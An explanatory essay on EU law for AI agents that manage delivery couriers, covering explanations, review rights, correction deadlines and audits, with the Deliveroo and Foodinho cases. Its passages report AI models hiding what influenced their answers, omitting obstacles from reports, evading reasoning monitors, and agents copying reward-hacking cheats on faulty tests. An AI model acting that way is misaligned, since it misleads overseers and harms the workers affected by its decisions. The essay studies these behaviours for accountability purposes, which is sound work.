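Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what drove the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so Marek should not take eight detailed pages as a sign of faithfulness.

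Other results are more encouraging. Without planting hints, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, and then whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each. They found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

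In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR used hints so complicated that a model could exploit them only by working through them in writing. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

These experiments suggest that the account agent's reasoning is more likely to include a cause if the agent has to work through it in writing. The agent would probably have to write out some of the work to compare Daria's GPS trail with those of twelve other couriers. Her spelling or a foreign name could influence it without any written work, much as the professor's opinion influenced the models that Chen and colleagues tested. The influences most likely to be discriminatory may therefore be the easiest to leave out of the written reasoning.

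These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

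A missing file is easier for the platform to deal with than a hidden influence. If the agent tried to open Daria's support messages, got an error and carried on, the log will show the failed attempt. The platform can list all failed steps at the top of the case file without relying on the model to report them. Marek would then know that nobody had read her messages, and could read them himself.

### Runs that turn out differently

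Unlike the points table, the agent may not reach the same result twice. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and small differences early in a run can lead to different steps later. By the time Daria complains, the supplier may also have updated the model, or the platform may have deleted some of the messages. The AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour as a weakness that comes with an agent's autonomy, and repeatability mechanisms and traceability as possible remedies.

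A platform can prepare for this by saving everything the agent received, everything it wrote and the exact version of the model. These records preserve the run that led to the suspension, but they don't show what would have happened with different data. To find out, engineers would have to rerun the agent. They might find that it recommends suspending Daria in 70 of 100 runs with the original evidence, and in 20 of 100 when they replace the dark selfie with a clear one. Marek could then no longer write that she would have kept her account with a better photo, only that a suspension would have been much less likely.

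This is still useful information, and it may satisfy the CJEU's suggestion to explain how different data would have affected the result. But in 30 of the 100 runs, the agent would have left Daria alone on the same evidence, so an honest explanation would include the fact that she was unlucky. The GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If chance can decide the case under that procedure, there is a good argument that the platform has to tell her so.

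Article 9 is also harder to satisfy. An agent has no fixed weights to disclose, so the platform has to measure which evidence usually matters. It could rerun 1,000 old cases, removing one kind of evidence at a time. If removing the complaints changes 310 recommendations, removing the GPS data changes 140 and removing the selfies changes 20, the platform can rank the evidence in that order. The ranking would be correct on average but might be wrong for Daria. It could also become outdated when the supplier updates the model, even if the platform has changed nothing, so the platform would have to repeat the test before switching to the new version, in time to inform couriers.

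### Explanations that pass through several agents

Companies often divide work among several agents. Suppose one agent reads customers' complaints, another checks locations, the account agent combines their findings, and a fourth drafts Marek's letter. A customer writes, "Nothing here, though my neighbour sometimes takes my deliveries in." The first agent passes this on as "customer confirms non-delivery". The account agent never receives the original message, so the explanation can be wrong even if it faithfully reports that agent's reasoning.

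The account agent's log doesn't show the mistake either, because it contains only the summary. Someone has to follow the case back to the first agent's log, which is simple if all four agents use the same case number but very slow otherwise. Each summary should also link to the original message so that Marek can open it.

Explaining a decision is harder when another company runs one of the agents, as it was for the bank that relied on SCHUFA's score. Daria's platform still has its duties under the directive, so it needs a contract that gives it access to the supplier's logs. Records may also conflict. If the location agent recorded "signal unreliable" but the draft letter describes the location as certain, the platform should explain the difference. The CJEU expected Dun & Bradstreet to do the same when its two accounts of CK's creditworthiness didn't match.

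### What a complete log can do

| Duty | What a complete log provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The data sources and tools that the agent has used in past cases | The relative importance of each, which requires tests |
| Explanation of one decision | Which of Daria's data the agent opened, when, and which steps failed | Which data made the difference |
| Written reasons | The evidence behind the facts in Marek's letter | Marek's own reasons |
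| "Logic involved" under the GDPR | The procedure the agent followed | The principles it applied, unless it followed written rules |

A log therefore provides much of what these duties require, provided that somebody makes it readable. Sending Daria all 40 pages would repeat the mistake of describing every step. The log also contains personal data about her and her customers, and the AEPD lists excessive data retention among the threats that agents bring. The platform should therefore keep the log long enough for couriers to challenge decisions, but not indefinitely.

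The log is most useful when the reason for an action is a simple fact. If the operations agent rejects a sole trader's €2,400 invoice as a duplicate, the company can tell him that the invoice has the same number as one it paid on 3 November. He can check this in a minute, and what happened inside the model makes little difference.

Some people would say the same about suspensions. People also give unfaithful reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Courts ask whether an employer's stated reasons are true and good enough to justify the decision, and have never required proof of what went on in a manager's brain. On this view, Marek has to give reasons he is prepared to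 defend, and if the meals turn out to have arrived, the suspension fails whatever caused the agent to recommend it.

This is a good answer to much of the problem, and it gives the platform a reason to have Marek write the letter himself. It works less well for the GDPR, which requires an explanation of the principles the system actually applied, not a justification found later. It also doesn't address the agent's influence on which cases Marek sees. Another courier may have the same two complaints and the same GPS gap but better spelling, and the agent may never send her file to Marek. His letter to Daria could then be entirely accurate without either of them knowing why he was reviewing her account.

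## Contesting a decision and having it corrected

Marek's letter allows Daria to reply that tall buildings distort GPS readings in that street and that the customer's entrance is around the back. Her practical ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected, called contestability, depends on what the platform must then do. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive each provide a procedure, but the directive goes further in requiring the company to correct a mistake.

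### The right to contest under the GDPR

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or consent to let software decide alone must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The operations agent rejected the sole trader's €2,400 invoice as a duplicate. If Article 22 applies to that rejection, he can explain that he mistakenly reused an old invoice number for a second job. Someone with the power to pay him must then read his message and look at both invoices.

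The GDPR leaves most of the procedure open. Article 12 gives the company a month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. If it refuses to act, it must give reasons. Article 22(3) does not expressly require the company to reverse a wrong decision. Courts would probably infer this duty, since the right to contest would be worthless if the company could agree with the trader and still not pay him. He may find it simpler to claim the money under his contract.

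These rights normally do not apply when a human has genuinely taken the decision. A courier whose platform follows the human decision rule therefore can't use Article 22(3) to contest a suspension and has to rely on the directive. If Ines, the cleaner, is a business user, she would have to use the complaint procedure in the 2019 regulation instead.

### The review under the directive

Article 11(2) lets Daria ask the platform to review any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, including the refusal to pay her €9 for a delivery. She doesn't need new evidence, and the directive sets no deadline for her request.

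The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving her request, and the reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A message saying only that the team has looked again and stands by its decision would not meet this standard. A better reply would address her point, for instance by reporting that nine of the last ten couriers at that address also appeared about 200 metres away.

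The word "human" appears in the article's heading, "Human review", but not in paragraph 2, so a platform might try to leave the review to an AI agent. The heading counts against this, as does recital 54, which refers to the human review of significant decisions. There is also a hint in the drafting history of a related role, the contact person. In the Council of the European Union's *Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), a collection of member states' comments on the draft, Sweden suggested deleting "human" from a recital about that person to match the article, but the final text kept the word.

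The article does not require a new reviewer either, so Marek is allowed to review his own decision. After defending it in writing, he may be slow to change his mind. Petra, the contact person named in his letter, would be a better choice.

Some couriers will stay quiet for fear of losing more work. The directive requires member states to protect couriers from adverse treatment for complaining. If a courier loses her account after using her rights and can establish facts that suggest a link, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason. The European Trade Union Confederation's guide, *Interpreting the Platform Work Directive* (2026), says this protection also covers preparations for a dismissal. According to a European Commission expert report cited in the guide, these include "shadow-banning", or quietly offering someone no more work.

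If the decision infringed Daria's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it, or to offer adequate compensation if that isn't possible. Either way, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Reopening Daria's account would not be enough if the software kept misplacing every courier in that street.

However, not every mistake infringes a person's rights. Recital 49 gives labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples of such rights. The false location reading probably counts as an infringement, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If all the data were correct but Marek drew the wrong conclusion from them, an employee might argue that the suspension was an unfair sanction under national employment law. A self-employed courier might have to find a right in her contract,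 which the platform may have written to let it close accounts on suspicion alone.

There are few public figures on how many deactivated workers ask for a review or how many get their accounts back. In the Texas survey mentioned earlier, nearly half of the deactivated workers were later cleared, but this does not show how many had appealed or how long it took. The directive will not by itself produce these figures, because Article 17 requires platforms to give authorities information such as how many people work through them and on what terms, but not how many asked for a review or succeeded in one.

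These figures matter because a review on request helps only the people who ask for it. In an earlier example, Marek and his colleagues wrongly suspended 16 couriers in a month. If half of them ask for a review and the reviewers correct three quarters of those cases, six couriers return to work. The platform could then truthfully report that 75% of justified complaints succeed, even though ten of the 16 couriers stay suspended.

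### A deadline that can pass before the reply

Suppose Marek permanently closes Daria's account on 4 December, in a country whose law copies the directive word for word. She spends ten days trying to find out what happened to the meals, then asks for a review.

| Day | Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 4 December | Marek closes the account |
| 10 | Monday 14 December | Daria requests a review |
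| 14 | Friday 18 December | Last day to correct the decision under Article 11(3) |
| 24 | Monday 28 December | Last day to reply under Article 11(2) |

Under Article 11(3), the platform has two weeks to correct a mistake, counted from "the adoption of the decision", not from the request for review. If Marek closes Daria's account on day 0 and she asks for a review on day 10, the platform has until day 24 to tell her whether it made a mistake, but it should have corrected that mistake by day 14. The two deadlines coincide only if she asks on the day Marek closes her account. If she waits until day 20, the time for correction has run out before the review begins.

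The French text of Article 11(3), in the European Union's *Directive Plateformes novembre 2024* (2024), also counts the two weeks for correction "à compter de l'adoption de la décision" (from the adoption of the decision), so the English wording is not a translation error. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2025) completed an unfinished definition in the English version and made a small wording change in the Maltese one, but left Article 11(3) unchanged, and the European Union kept the wording in its consolidated text. Recital 49, however, calls for correction "without undue delay" and applies the two-week limit only to the reply.

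ETUC reads the article literally, as requiring the platform to correct the decision within two weeks of making it, and to pay compensation if it is too late to put the problem right. "Too late" should not simply mean after day 14, because the platform could then avoid restoring Daria's account by waiting until day 15 and offering her money. The article allows compensation instead of correction only where correction "is not possible", and the platform can reopen an account on day 24 as easily as on day 14. The duty to correct should therefore continue after the deadline, and the platform should also be answerable for being late.

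The platform must rectify "that decision" within two weeks of the adoption of "the decision", which most naturally means the same decision both times. The directive also describes the outcome of the review as a reply. This wording makes it difficult for a platform to count the two weeks from its decision on the review, which would give it until day 38.

Article 11(3) does not mention a request, and the text makes most sense if the duty to correct does not depend on one. The platform would then have two weeks to find and correct its own mistakes, and a courier's request would be a separate way to uncover those it had missed. This is demanding because the platform must notice an error before it can correct it. For suspensions, it could still do so by having a second employee recheck each one within ten days. For errors that come to light later, "without undue delay" is a sensible standard.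 Courts have not yet had the chance to choose between these readings.

Most member states have yet to write their laws, so they can still remove the difficulty. Counting the two weeks from the date of the reply would be risky, because the directive sets minimum protections and this would give couriers less than its wording requires. A safer solution would keep the existing deadline and require the platform to correct any error it finds after that deadline by the day it replies. Daria would then get her account back by 28 December.

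### Evidence that the decision was wrong

Even a prompt and honest review may not help Daria if she can't show that the platform made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations of an automated decision do not give people enough grounds to overturn it.

They distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse means telling the person what to change, such as paying off a debt before applying for another loan, on the assumption that the decision was right. Someone who contests a decision claims it was wrong from the start. Telling Daria that a clearer selfie would have kept her score below 80 is recourse, which may help her next time but doesn't show that she delivered the meals.

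A decision can be wrong in two ways. Let *y* be 1 if a courier took the meals and 0 if she didn't. The platform can't observe *y*, so it relies on data about her, *x*. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that a courier with those data took the meals, and *τ* the threshold above which the platform is willing to suspend. The evidence warrants a suspension if *p(x) > τ*. But the platform doesn't know *p* and may have recorded *x* incorrectly, so it acts on its own estimate of the probability, based on the data it has.

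Suppose the suspension threshold *τ* is 0.9 and the software estimates a 0.95 probability that Daria took meals. If the true probability for someone with her correct data is only 0.7, the suspension is wrong by the platform's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "epistemically contestable". If 0.95 is right, the platform has applied its rule correctly, but about five in every 100 couriers with such data are innocent. If Daria is one of them, her suspension is "normatively contestable", because the platform only wants to suspend couriers who took meals.

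An explanation may not establish either kind of error. Suppose the platform tells Daria that a distance of 200 metres added 25 points but that 300 metres would have added only 15. It is odd for a greater distance to look less suspicious, so the software is probably wrong somewhere. But the mistake may be in the 15 points rather than her 25. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same weakness in three standard explanation methods. Even combined with common sense, the results show only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

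The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to reverse a decision:

- Some of the data about the person are wrong, and the correct data would lead to a different result.
- The decision maker overlooked a fact that overturns the result.
- Other models that are just as well supported reach conflicting results about the person.

Daria has a reasonable chance of finding the first two. She can request her location record and compare it with a map, and she may know facts the platform has missed. The customer's remark that a neighbour sometimes takes in deliveries could help her a great deal, but the platform might withhold it because it contains other people's data. Evidence from other models is much harder to get, because someone would have to build and run them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to these forms of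 evidence. The CJEU's judgment on CK's phone contract supports their argument as it applies to a person's own data, but it did not guarantee CK access even to the formula the agency had used.

Something like the third kind of evidence may be easier to produce for the account agent, because engineers can rerun the case. If the agent recommends suspension in 55 of 100 runs on the same evidence, the platform will struggle to argue that those 55 runs are right and the other 45 are mistakes. Daria can't run this test herself, so the reviewer should run it before replying to her.

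The paper's approach is to hold a platform to its own standards. This suits most disputes, because the two sides usually settle them by negotiation. The approach does not help Daria argue that the threshold itself is too low.

### When an agent has acted

People can't request a review of something they don't know about. The platform has to send Daria written reasons unprompted only for serious decisions, such as a suspension. If the account agent delays €11 of her pay or gives her support messages low priority, she may blame the bank or a busy help desk. The sole trader may wait a month before he asks about his invoice, and may never learn that an agent rejected it. A list in the app of everything the agent had changed on Daria's account would at least show her what to ask about.

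An agent's later actions may also build on its first error. Suppose it misreads a complaint and writes "probable fraud" in its notes. The next day it holds back €11 because of the note. Another agent, which gives reliable couriers first choice of weekend shifts, reads the note and moves Daria down the list. She works less, and in January the account agent takes her reduced activity as a sign that someone else is using her account. If Marek only releases the €11, the note and its other consequences remain, and Daria may face a suspension in February.

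Article 11(3) should require the platform to remove the note, because the platform must avoid similar decisions in future. The GDPR also gives Daria the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the platform must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the data. To repair the note's other effects, the platform needs records of which later actions relied on the note.

Two weeks is also a long time to wait for a reply when an agent can act in seconds. Suppose the operations agent lowers the fraud threshold from 80 to 70, and reviewers then approve 15 extra suspensions a day. The first complaint arrives on day 10, and the platform replies on day 24. By then, the change has led to about 360 extra suspensions, and the platform has reconsidered one of them.

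Some of an agent's actions can't be reversed. A bank may be unable to recover a mistaken payment once the recipient has spent it, and a customer who has read a message calling Daria a suspected thief can't be made to forget it. An agent that deletes her location record could also harm her by destroying evidence she needs for the review. When an action can't be undone, even a courier who wins her review may get only an apology and some money.

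### Pausing, undoing and compensating

The platform could pause a suspension while it reviews the case, but Article 11 does not require this. Daria may have an argument under Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data restrict a company's use of those data while it checks them. She could dispute the GPS reading and argue that the platform can't keep her account closed based on data it isn't allowed to use. The platform could answer that it has already made the decision, or that it needs the data to protect customers. Daria's argument appears to be untested.

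There is also a practical case for a pause. Suppose Daria earns €350 a week, and a dishonest courier would steal two meals a week worth €25 each. If *p* is the probability that Daria is stealing, letting her work costs the platform an average of €50 × *p* a week, while keeping her out costs her an average of €350 × (1 − *p*). The first amount is smaller when *p* is below 0.875, so a platform that gave her losses the same weight as its own would let her work unless it was at least 87.5% sure of her guilt. It could reduce the risk of theft by having customers give her a code when they receive their food. The calculation changes if someone could get hurt, and a driver accused of assault should not keep driving during the review.

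In a different dispute, ETUC argues that platforms should not be able to delay an order to employ their couriers by challenging it. It reasons that such a pause is meant to prevent irreversible injustice, and an authority can reverse the order if the platform wins. By the same reasoning, an agent's reversible actions could go ahead while its irreversible ones wait.

The platform can reopen Daria's suspended account in seconds, but if it does so only on day 24, she has already lost about €1,200. Article 11(3) treats compensation as the alternative when correction is not possible. Both remedies can apply here, because the platform can restore the account but not the lost working days. Article 18 of the directive separately requires a right to redress, including adequate compensation, when someone infringes a courier's rights.

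Neither article defines "adequate", and ETUC wants national laws to do so. One simple rule would pay Daria her average earnings from the eight weeks before the closure for as long as her account was wrongly closed. She also needs a way to collect the money. ETUC points out that for a worker who loses three days' pay through a wrongful suspension, going to court may cost more than it is worth. It recommends an independent administrative procedure for disputes that remain after the platform's own review.

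The two agents call for different combinations of these remedies.

| Remedy | Account agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Let the courier work during the review unless someone could get hurt | Hold irreversible actions, such as large payments, before they happen |
| Undo | Reopen the account, remove false notes and repair later actions that relied on them | Restore earlier code and settings, recover deleted files and pay wrongly rejected invoices |
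| Compensate | Pay for working days lost before the correction | Pay for losses that remain, such as a trader's bank charges |

Pausing a decision is the most valuable remedy for the account agent's mistakes, because a courier can't wait 24 days for her income. The operations agent takes too many steps for the company to hold each one for two weeks in case someone objects. It is better to undo that agent's mistakes, which requires the company to prepare before the agent starts work. The company can save each version of its code, keep deleted files for 30 days, and collect payments into one daily batch so that an employee can stop a mistaken one. These precautions also protect people who never find out that an agent nearly harmed them.

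### When AI agents file the challenges

Daria could use an AI agent of her own to read Marek's letter, request her location record, compare it with a map and ask for a review that same evening, when the directive's two deadlines still coincide. This could help the many people who don't know their rights or struggle to write a complaint in the platform's language. The law would probably treat the agent as a tool for making her own request, not as one of the representatives who may also file for her. That role depends on national law and practice and belongs to bodies such as trade unions.

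Couriers could use the same tool to challenge every small decision. If 20,000 couriers each filed one challenge a week and each review took 15 minutes, the platform would need 5,000 hours of review a week, or about 125 full-time reviewers. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse, or charge a fee for, requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Article 11 of the directive has no such exception, and the platform may not punish couriers for complaining.

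The platform would be tempted to have its own agent write the replies. Daria's agent could answer within seconds, and the two might exchange long, detailed letters that no person read. Even if every reply was precise and well substantiated, Daria would not have received a human review.

Software could still reduce the workload if the platform let it grant challenges but not refuse them. If reviewers cost €24 an hour, a 15-minute review of a €9 claim costs €6. Paying all claims without review loses €9 on each false one, which is cheaper than reviewing them as long as fewer than two thirds are false. That share would probably rise once couriers' agents detected that the platform paid automatically, so the platform would have to check a random sample and look more closely at accounts that claim unusually often.

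Mass filing could also improve reviews. If 300 couriers dispute GPS readings from the same street, one thorough investigation can resolve all their cases, and it is more likely to find that tall buildings caused the errors than 300 separate 15-minute reviews. The platform would still have to handle complaints about lost accounts before claims for €9. Otherwise, a courier who had lost her whole income and written her own complaint could wait behind thousands of automated ones.

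## Checking the whole system as well as single decisions

A review starts with one decision about one courier. Marek can study Daria's complaints, location record and selfie carefully and still not notice that the software treats one group of couriers worse than the rest, because her file contains nothing about anyone else.

Suppose the platform suspends 400 of its 20,000 couriers in a month, and 200 of those suspended are among the 5,000 couriers with foreign-sounding names. Couriers in this group are three times as likely as the others to be suspended (4% compared with 1.3%). Every file contains two complaints and a GPS gap, and every suspension looks reasonable. Some customers may be quicker to report a courier with a foreign name, or these couriers may more often work late at night, when more meals go missing regardless of who delivers them. To find out, somebody has to compare couriers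 who work the same hours in the same districts, and Marek has no reason to do that while he reviews one file.

Review on request also requires a decision that someone can object to, and a system can do a lot of harm without producing one.

### Deliveroo's booking system

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their sessions for the following week on Mondays. The 15% with the best statistics could start booking at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. One rider testified that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the top group, between 13 and 17 in the middle group, and one or two in the last. Riders lost points for reliability if they did not log in within 15 minutes of the start of a session they had booked. They gained points by working on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

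Three local unions sued in December 2019 without naming any rider who had lost work. Italian law lets an organisation do this if discrimination affects a group whose members cannot be directly identified. The Tribunale di Bologna accepted the claim on 31 December 2020 and did not require the unions to show that any riders were members. If the law had required a named rider who had lost work, the case might never have come to court, because a rider who stayed at work for fear of dropping into the last group had no decision to challenge. A union official testified that this fear made riders reluctant to strike.

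Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striking rider would have had to turn up for work to protect her score. Cancelling well in advance would also have protected it, but the platform could then have found a replacement, and the strike would have had no effect. Deliveroo answered that its system had no information on why riders missed sessions, and was not meant to have any. The court saw this "blindness" as the problem, because the system treated a rider who did not feel like working the same as one who was ill, on strike or looking after a sick child. A rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the company can justify it.

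Deliveroo's own witness weakened its case by saying that the company did restore riders' statistics in two situations, after certain accidents and when its site crashed. The court concluded that Deliveroo could have made other exceptions and had chosen not to. The company also never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics. This counted against Deliveroo because, once the unions had presented facts that suggested discrimination, the company had to prove that it had not discriminated.

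Deliveroo had dropped the priority groups two months before the ruling, so the court could not order it to stop using them. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling on its website. According to *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernandez Sanchez, 2021), this was the first time a European court had questioned an algorithmic management system. Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with bookings, so if the company is right, "Frank" is the wrong name for the system in this case.

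### What inspectors found at Glovo's Italian company

A court mostly sees the evidence the two sides present, but a data protection authority can send inspectors to examine the company's systems. Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy, has been inspected this way twice.

Inspectors first visited Foodinho in July 2019. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its algorithms for booking sessions and assigning orders did not discriminate. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) describes this as the authority's first decision about riders. A Milan court annulled the decision in 2022, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2023. The decision then became final because Foodinho did not continue the case.

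The second investigation began with a single account, belonging to Sebastian Galassi, who died after a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while he was delivering for the company. An automatic message then told him that his account was deactivated. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the Italian authority, records Foodinho's explanation that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the standard message had gone out by mistake.

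The inspectors then asked for the records of every closed account, which a review of a single decision would not have required. They counted 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 temporary blocks in 2022. That is about one and a half blocks for each of the 36,545 couriers who worked that year. The software imposed the blocks automatically, for example when a document had expired.

Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people really decided on deactivations. The report covered a period with noticeably fewer deactivations a day than the inspectors found over the whole year, and it did not count the blocks in the reviewers' workload. The experts had relied on averages for the approval of new couriers' documents, but the detailed records showed peaks when staff would have had to check documents faster than the experts themselves thought a person could. A courier who suspects that nobody read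 her file could hardly prove it this way, because she would need the times of thousands of other reviews.

The inspectors also found several faults that would have been invisible in a single file:

- Employees of outside call centres had deactivated numerous couriers, and Foodinho could not show that it had told them how to decide.
- A bug sometimes closed the app during the selfie check, and the server recorded a failed attempt. Foodinho acknowledged that this could have led to unjustified blocks, and it stopped using the check for some months.
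- The software gave every courier a second rating, meant for a business model that Glovo did not use in Italy. The company's representatives told the inspectors that they did not know what this rating meant.
- The app collected couriers' locations outside their booked sessions. Until August 2023 it did so even when it was closed, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

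If Marek had reviewed a courier blocked by the selfie bug, he would have seen a failed check in her file and might have upheld the block. To find the bug, someone had to compare the failed checks with the app's crashes.

Foodinho's main score decided who could book sessions first, much as Deliveroo's had done. In Florence, 45% of it depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work at busy times and 5% on missed sessions. The software also adjusted each courier's score relative to the others in the city. If the lowest score was 4 and the highest 5, it stretched that range to run from 0 to 5, so a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1. Couriers could not have discovered this from their own ratings. They could see how many customers had given them a thumbs-down, but not for which orders, so the ratings were very hard to contest.

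The company denied any risk of discrimination because the score did not use data such as sex or ethnic origin. The authority considered the risk evident. It reasoned that customers' ratings can reflect how they perceive a courier, and that measures of delivery performance can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. It did not claim to have measured such an effect.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and banned it from processing couriers' biometric data. The company also had to train its staff, let them disregard the algorithm's output, and begin regular checks of the algorithm's accuracy within 60 days. It also had to check for discriminatory uses of customer ratings, and repeat the check whenever it changed how the algorithm used those ratings. According to the authority, the company had made no significant changes after the 2021 decision, so a single inspection is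 evidently not enough.

Outside campaigners contributed too, by analysing the data traffic from the couriers' app. They found that the app was passing information to third parties, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. Foodinho told the authority that it had not known about this.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali also inspected Deliveroo's Italian company in June 2019, in an investigation it had opened on its own initiative, and issued its decision in July 2021. By then, Deliveroo had stopped using priority groups for booking. An inspection can find what no complaint would reveal, but the system may have changed by the time anyone acts on the findings.

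### What platforms must now check themselves

Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the authority adopted its second Foodinho decision two days after the EU published the Platform Work Directive. The directive requires platforms to look for such faults themselves rather than wait for an inspection.

Article 7 bans some uses of data outright. A platform's automated systems may not read couriers' private conversations, track them when they are off duty, process data on their emotional state, or predict whether they will strike or join a union. The systems also may not infer such things as health, ethnic origin, migration status or religion. The bans apply from the start of recruitment.

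The account agent could break these rules without being instructed to. It reads couriers' messages to the support desk, and a language model may well note that a courier "sounds angry and is talking to others about pay". The platform can search the agent's notes for such remarks. Since the notes may leave out what influenced the agent, the platform should also test it, for example by adding a mention of a union meeting to 100 old messages and checking whether the agent's recommendations change.

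Article 7 would not have stopped Deliveroo's booking system, which discriminated without inferring anything about riders. The article bans inferring a rider's illness from data, but it does not prevent her from telling an employee that she was ill and having her statistics corrected. Deliveroo made such corrections after accidents. The article therefore does not require platforms to stay "blind", though they might cite it as a reason to do so.

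The ban on inferring ethnic origin makes discrimination harder to measure. If the platform's decision-making software sorted couriers by how foreign their names sounded, even to compare suspension rates, it would probably break the rule. Workers' representatives could run a voluntary survey instead, within the GDPR's limits on sensitive data. The platform could also give the agent 500 old files twice, changing only the courier's name, without inferring any real courier's origin. That test would reveal bias in the agent but not prejudice among customers, because the customer complaints would be the same in both versions of each file.

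The other duties involve couriers or their representatives, though the self-employed have fewer rights.

| Duty | What the platform must do | Role of workers' representatives | Role of representatives of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 8) | Assess the risks of processing couriers' data and ask for couriers' views | Give their views and receive the assessment | The same, on data protection |
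| Evaluation (Article 10) | Examine how automated decisions affect couriers, at least every two years | Take part and receive the results | Receive the results, on data protection |
| Consultation (Article 13) | Consult before deciding to introduce or substantially change a system | Give an opinion, with an expert's help | None under the directive |

The GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people from a use of data, if those risks are likely to be high. Foodinho had argued that it needed no such assessment for its score because it did not make automated decisions. Article 8 rules this argument out by classing every automated monitoring or decision-making system on a platform as high-risk.

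The evaluation under Article 10 has to cover how individual decisions affect couriers, including their equal treatment. The European Union requires platforms to have enough staff for this work, with the training and authority to override the software, but sets no number. If each case took an hour, a platform with as many closed accounts as Foodinho could examine a random 2% of them in about 1,200 hours a year, which one full-time employee could do.

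Those employees may find that the platform should switch off a system that saves it money, so the directive protects them from dismissal "or its equivalent" and from other adverse treatment. Platforms could also hire an outside firm for the evaluation and end its contract after a critical report. It is unclear whether that counts as the equivalent of dismissal.

Article 11 requires a platform that has infringed a courier's rights to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Article 10 imposes the same duty when the evaluation finds an infringement that nobody complained about, or a high risk of discrimination.

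Representatives who have to give an opinion on an algorithm will often need help. Article 13 lets them choose an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. The directive uses "workers" to mean people in an employment relationship, so a platform with 20,000 self-employed couriers and 200 office employees could argue that it is below the limit. The presumption of employment would defeat this argument if it applied to enough of the couriers, but settling whether it does may take years.

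### When agents copy each other

Checks on single decisions have a further weakness if the platform uses many agents that can read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads between them. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how someone measures the work.

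The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions were not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

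In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it.

This 34% is hard to interpret because Vaid describes no comparison group in that experiment that hadn't seen a cheat. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In a different experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with the record still empty, after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. A separate test is more convincing. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%.

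Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

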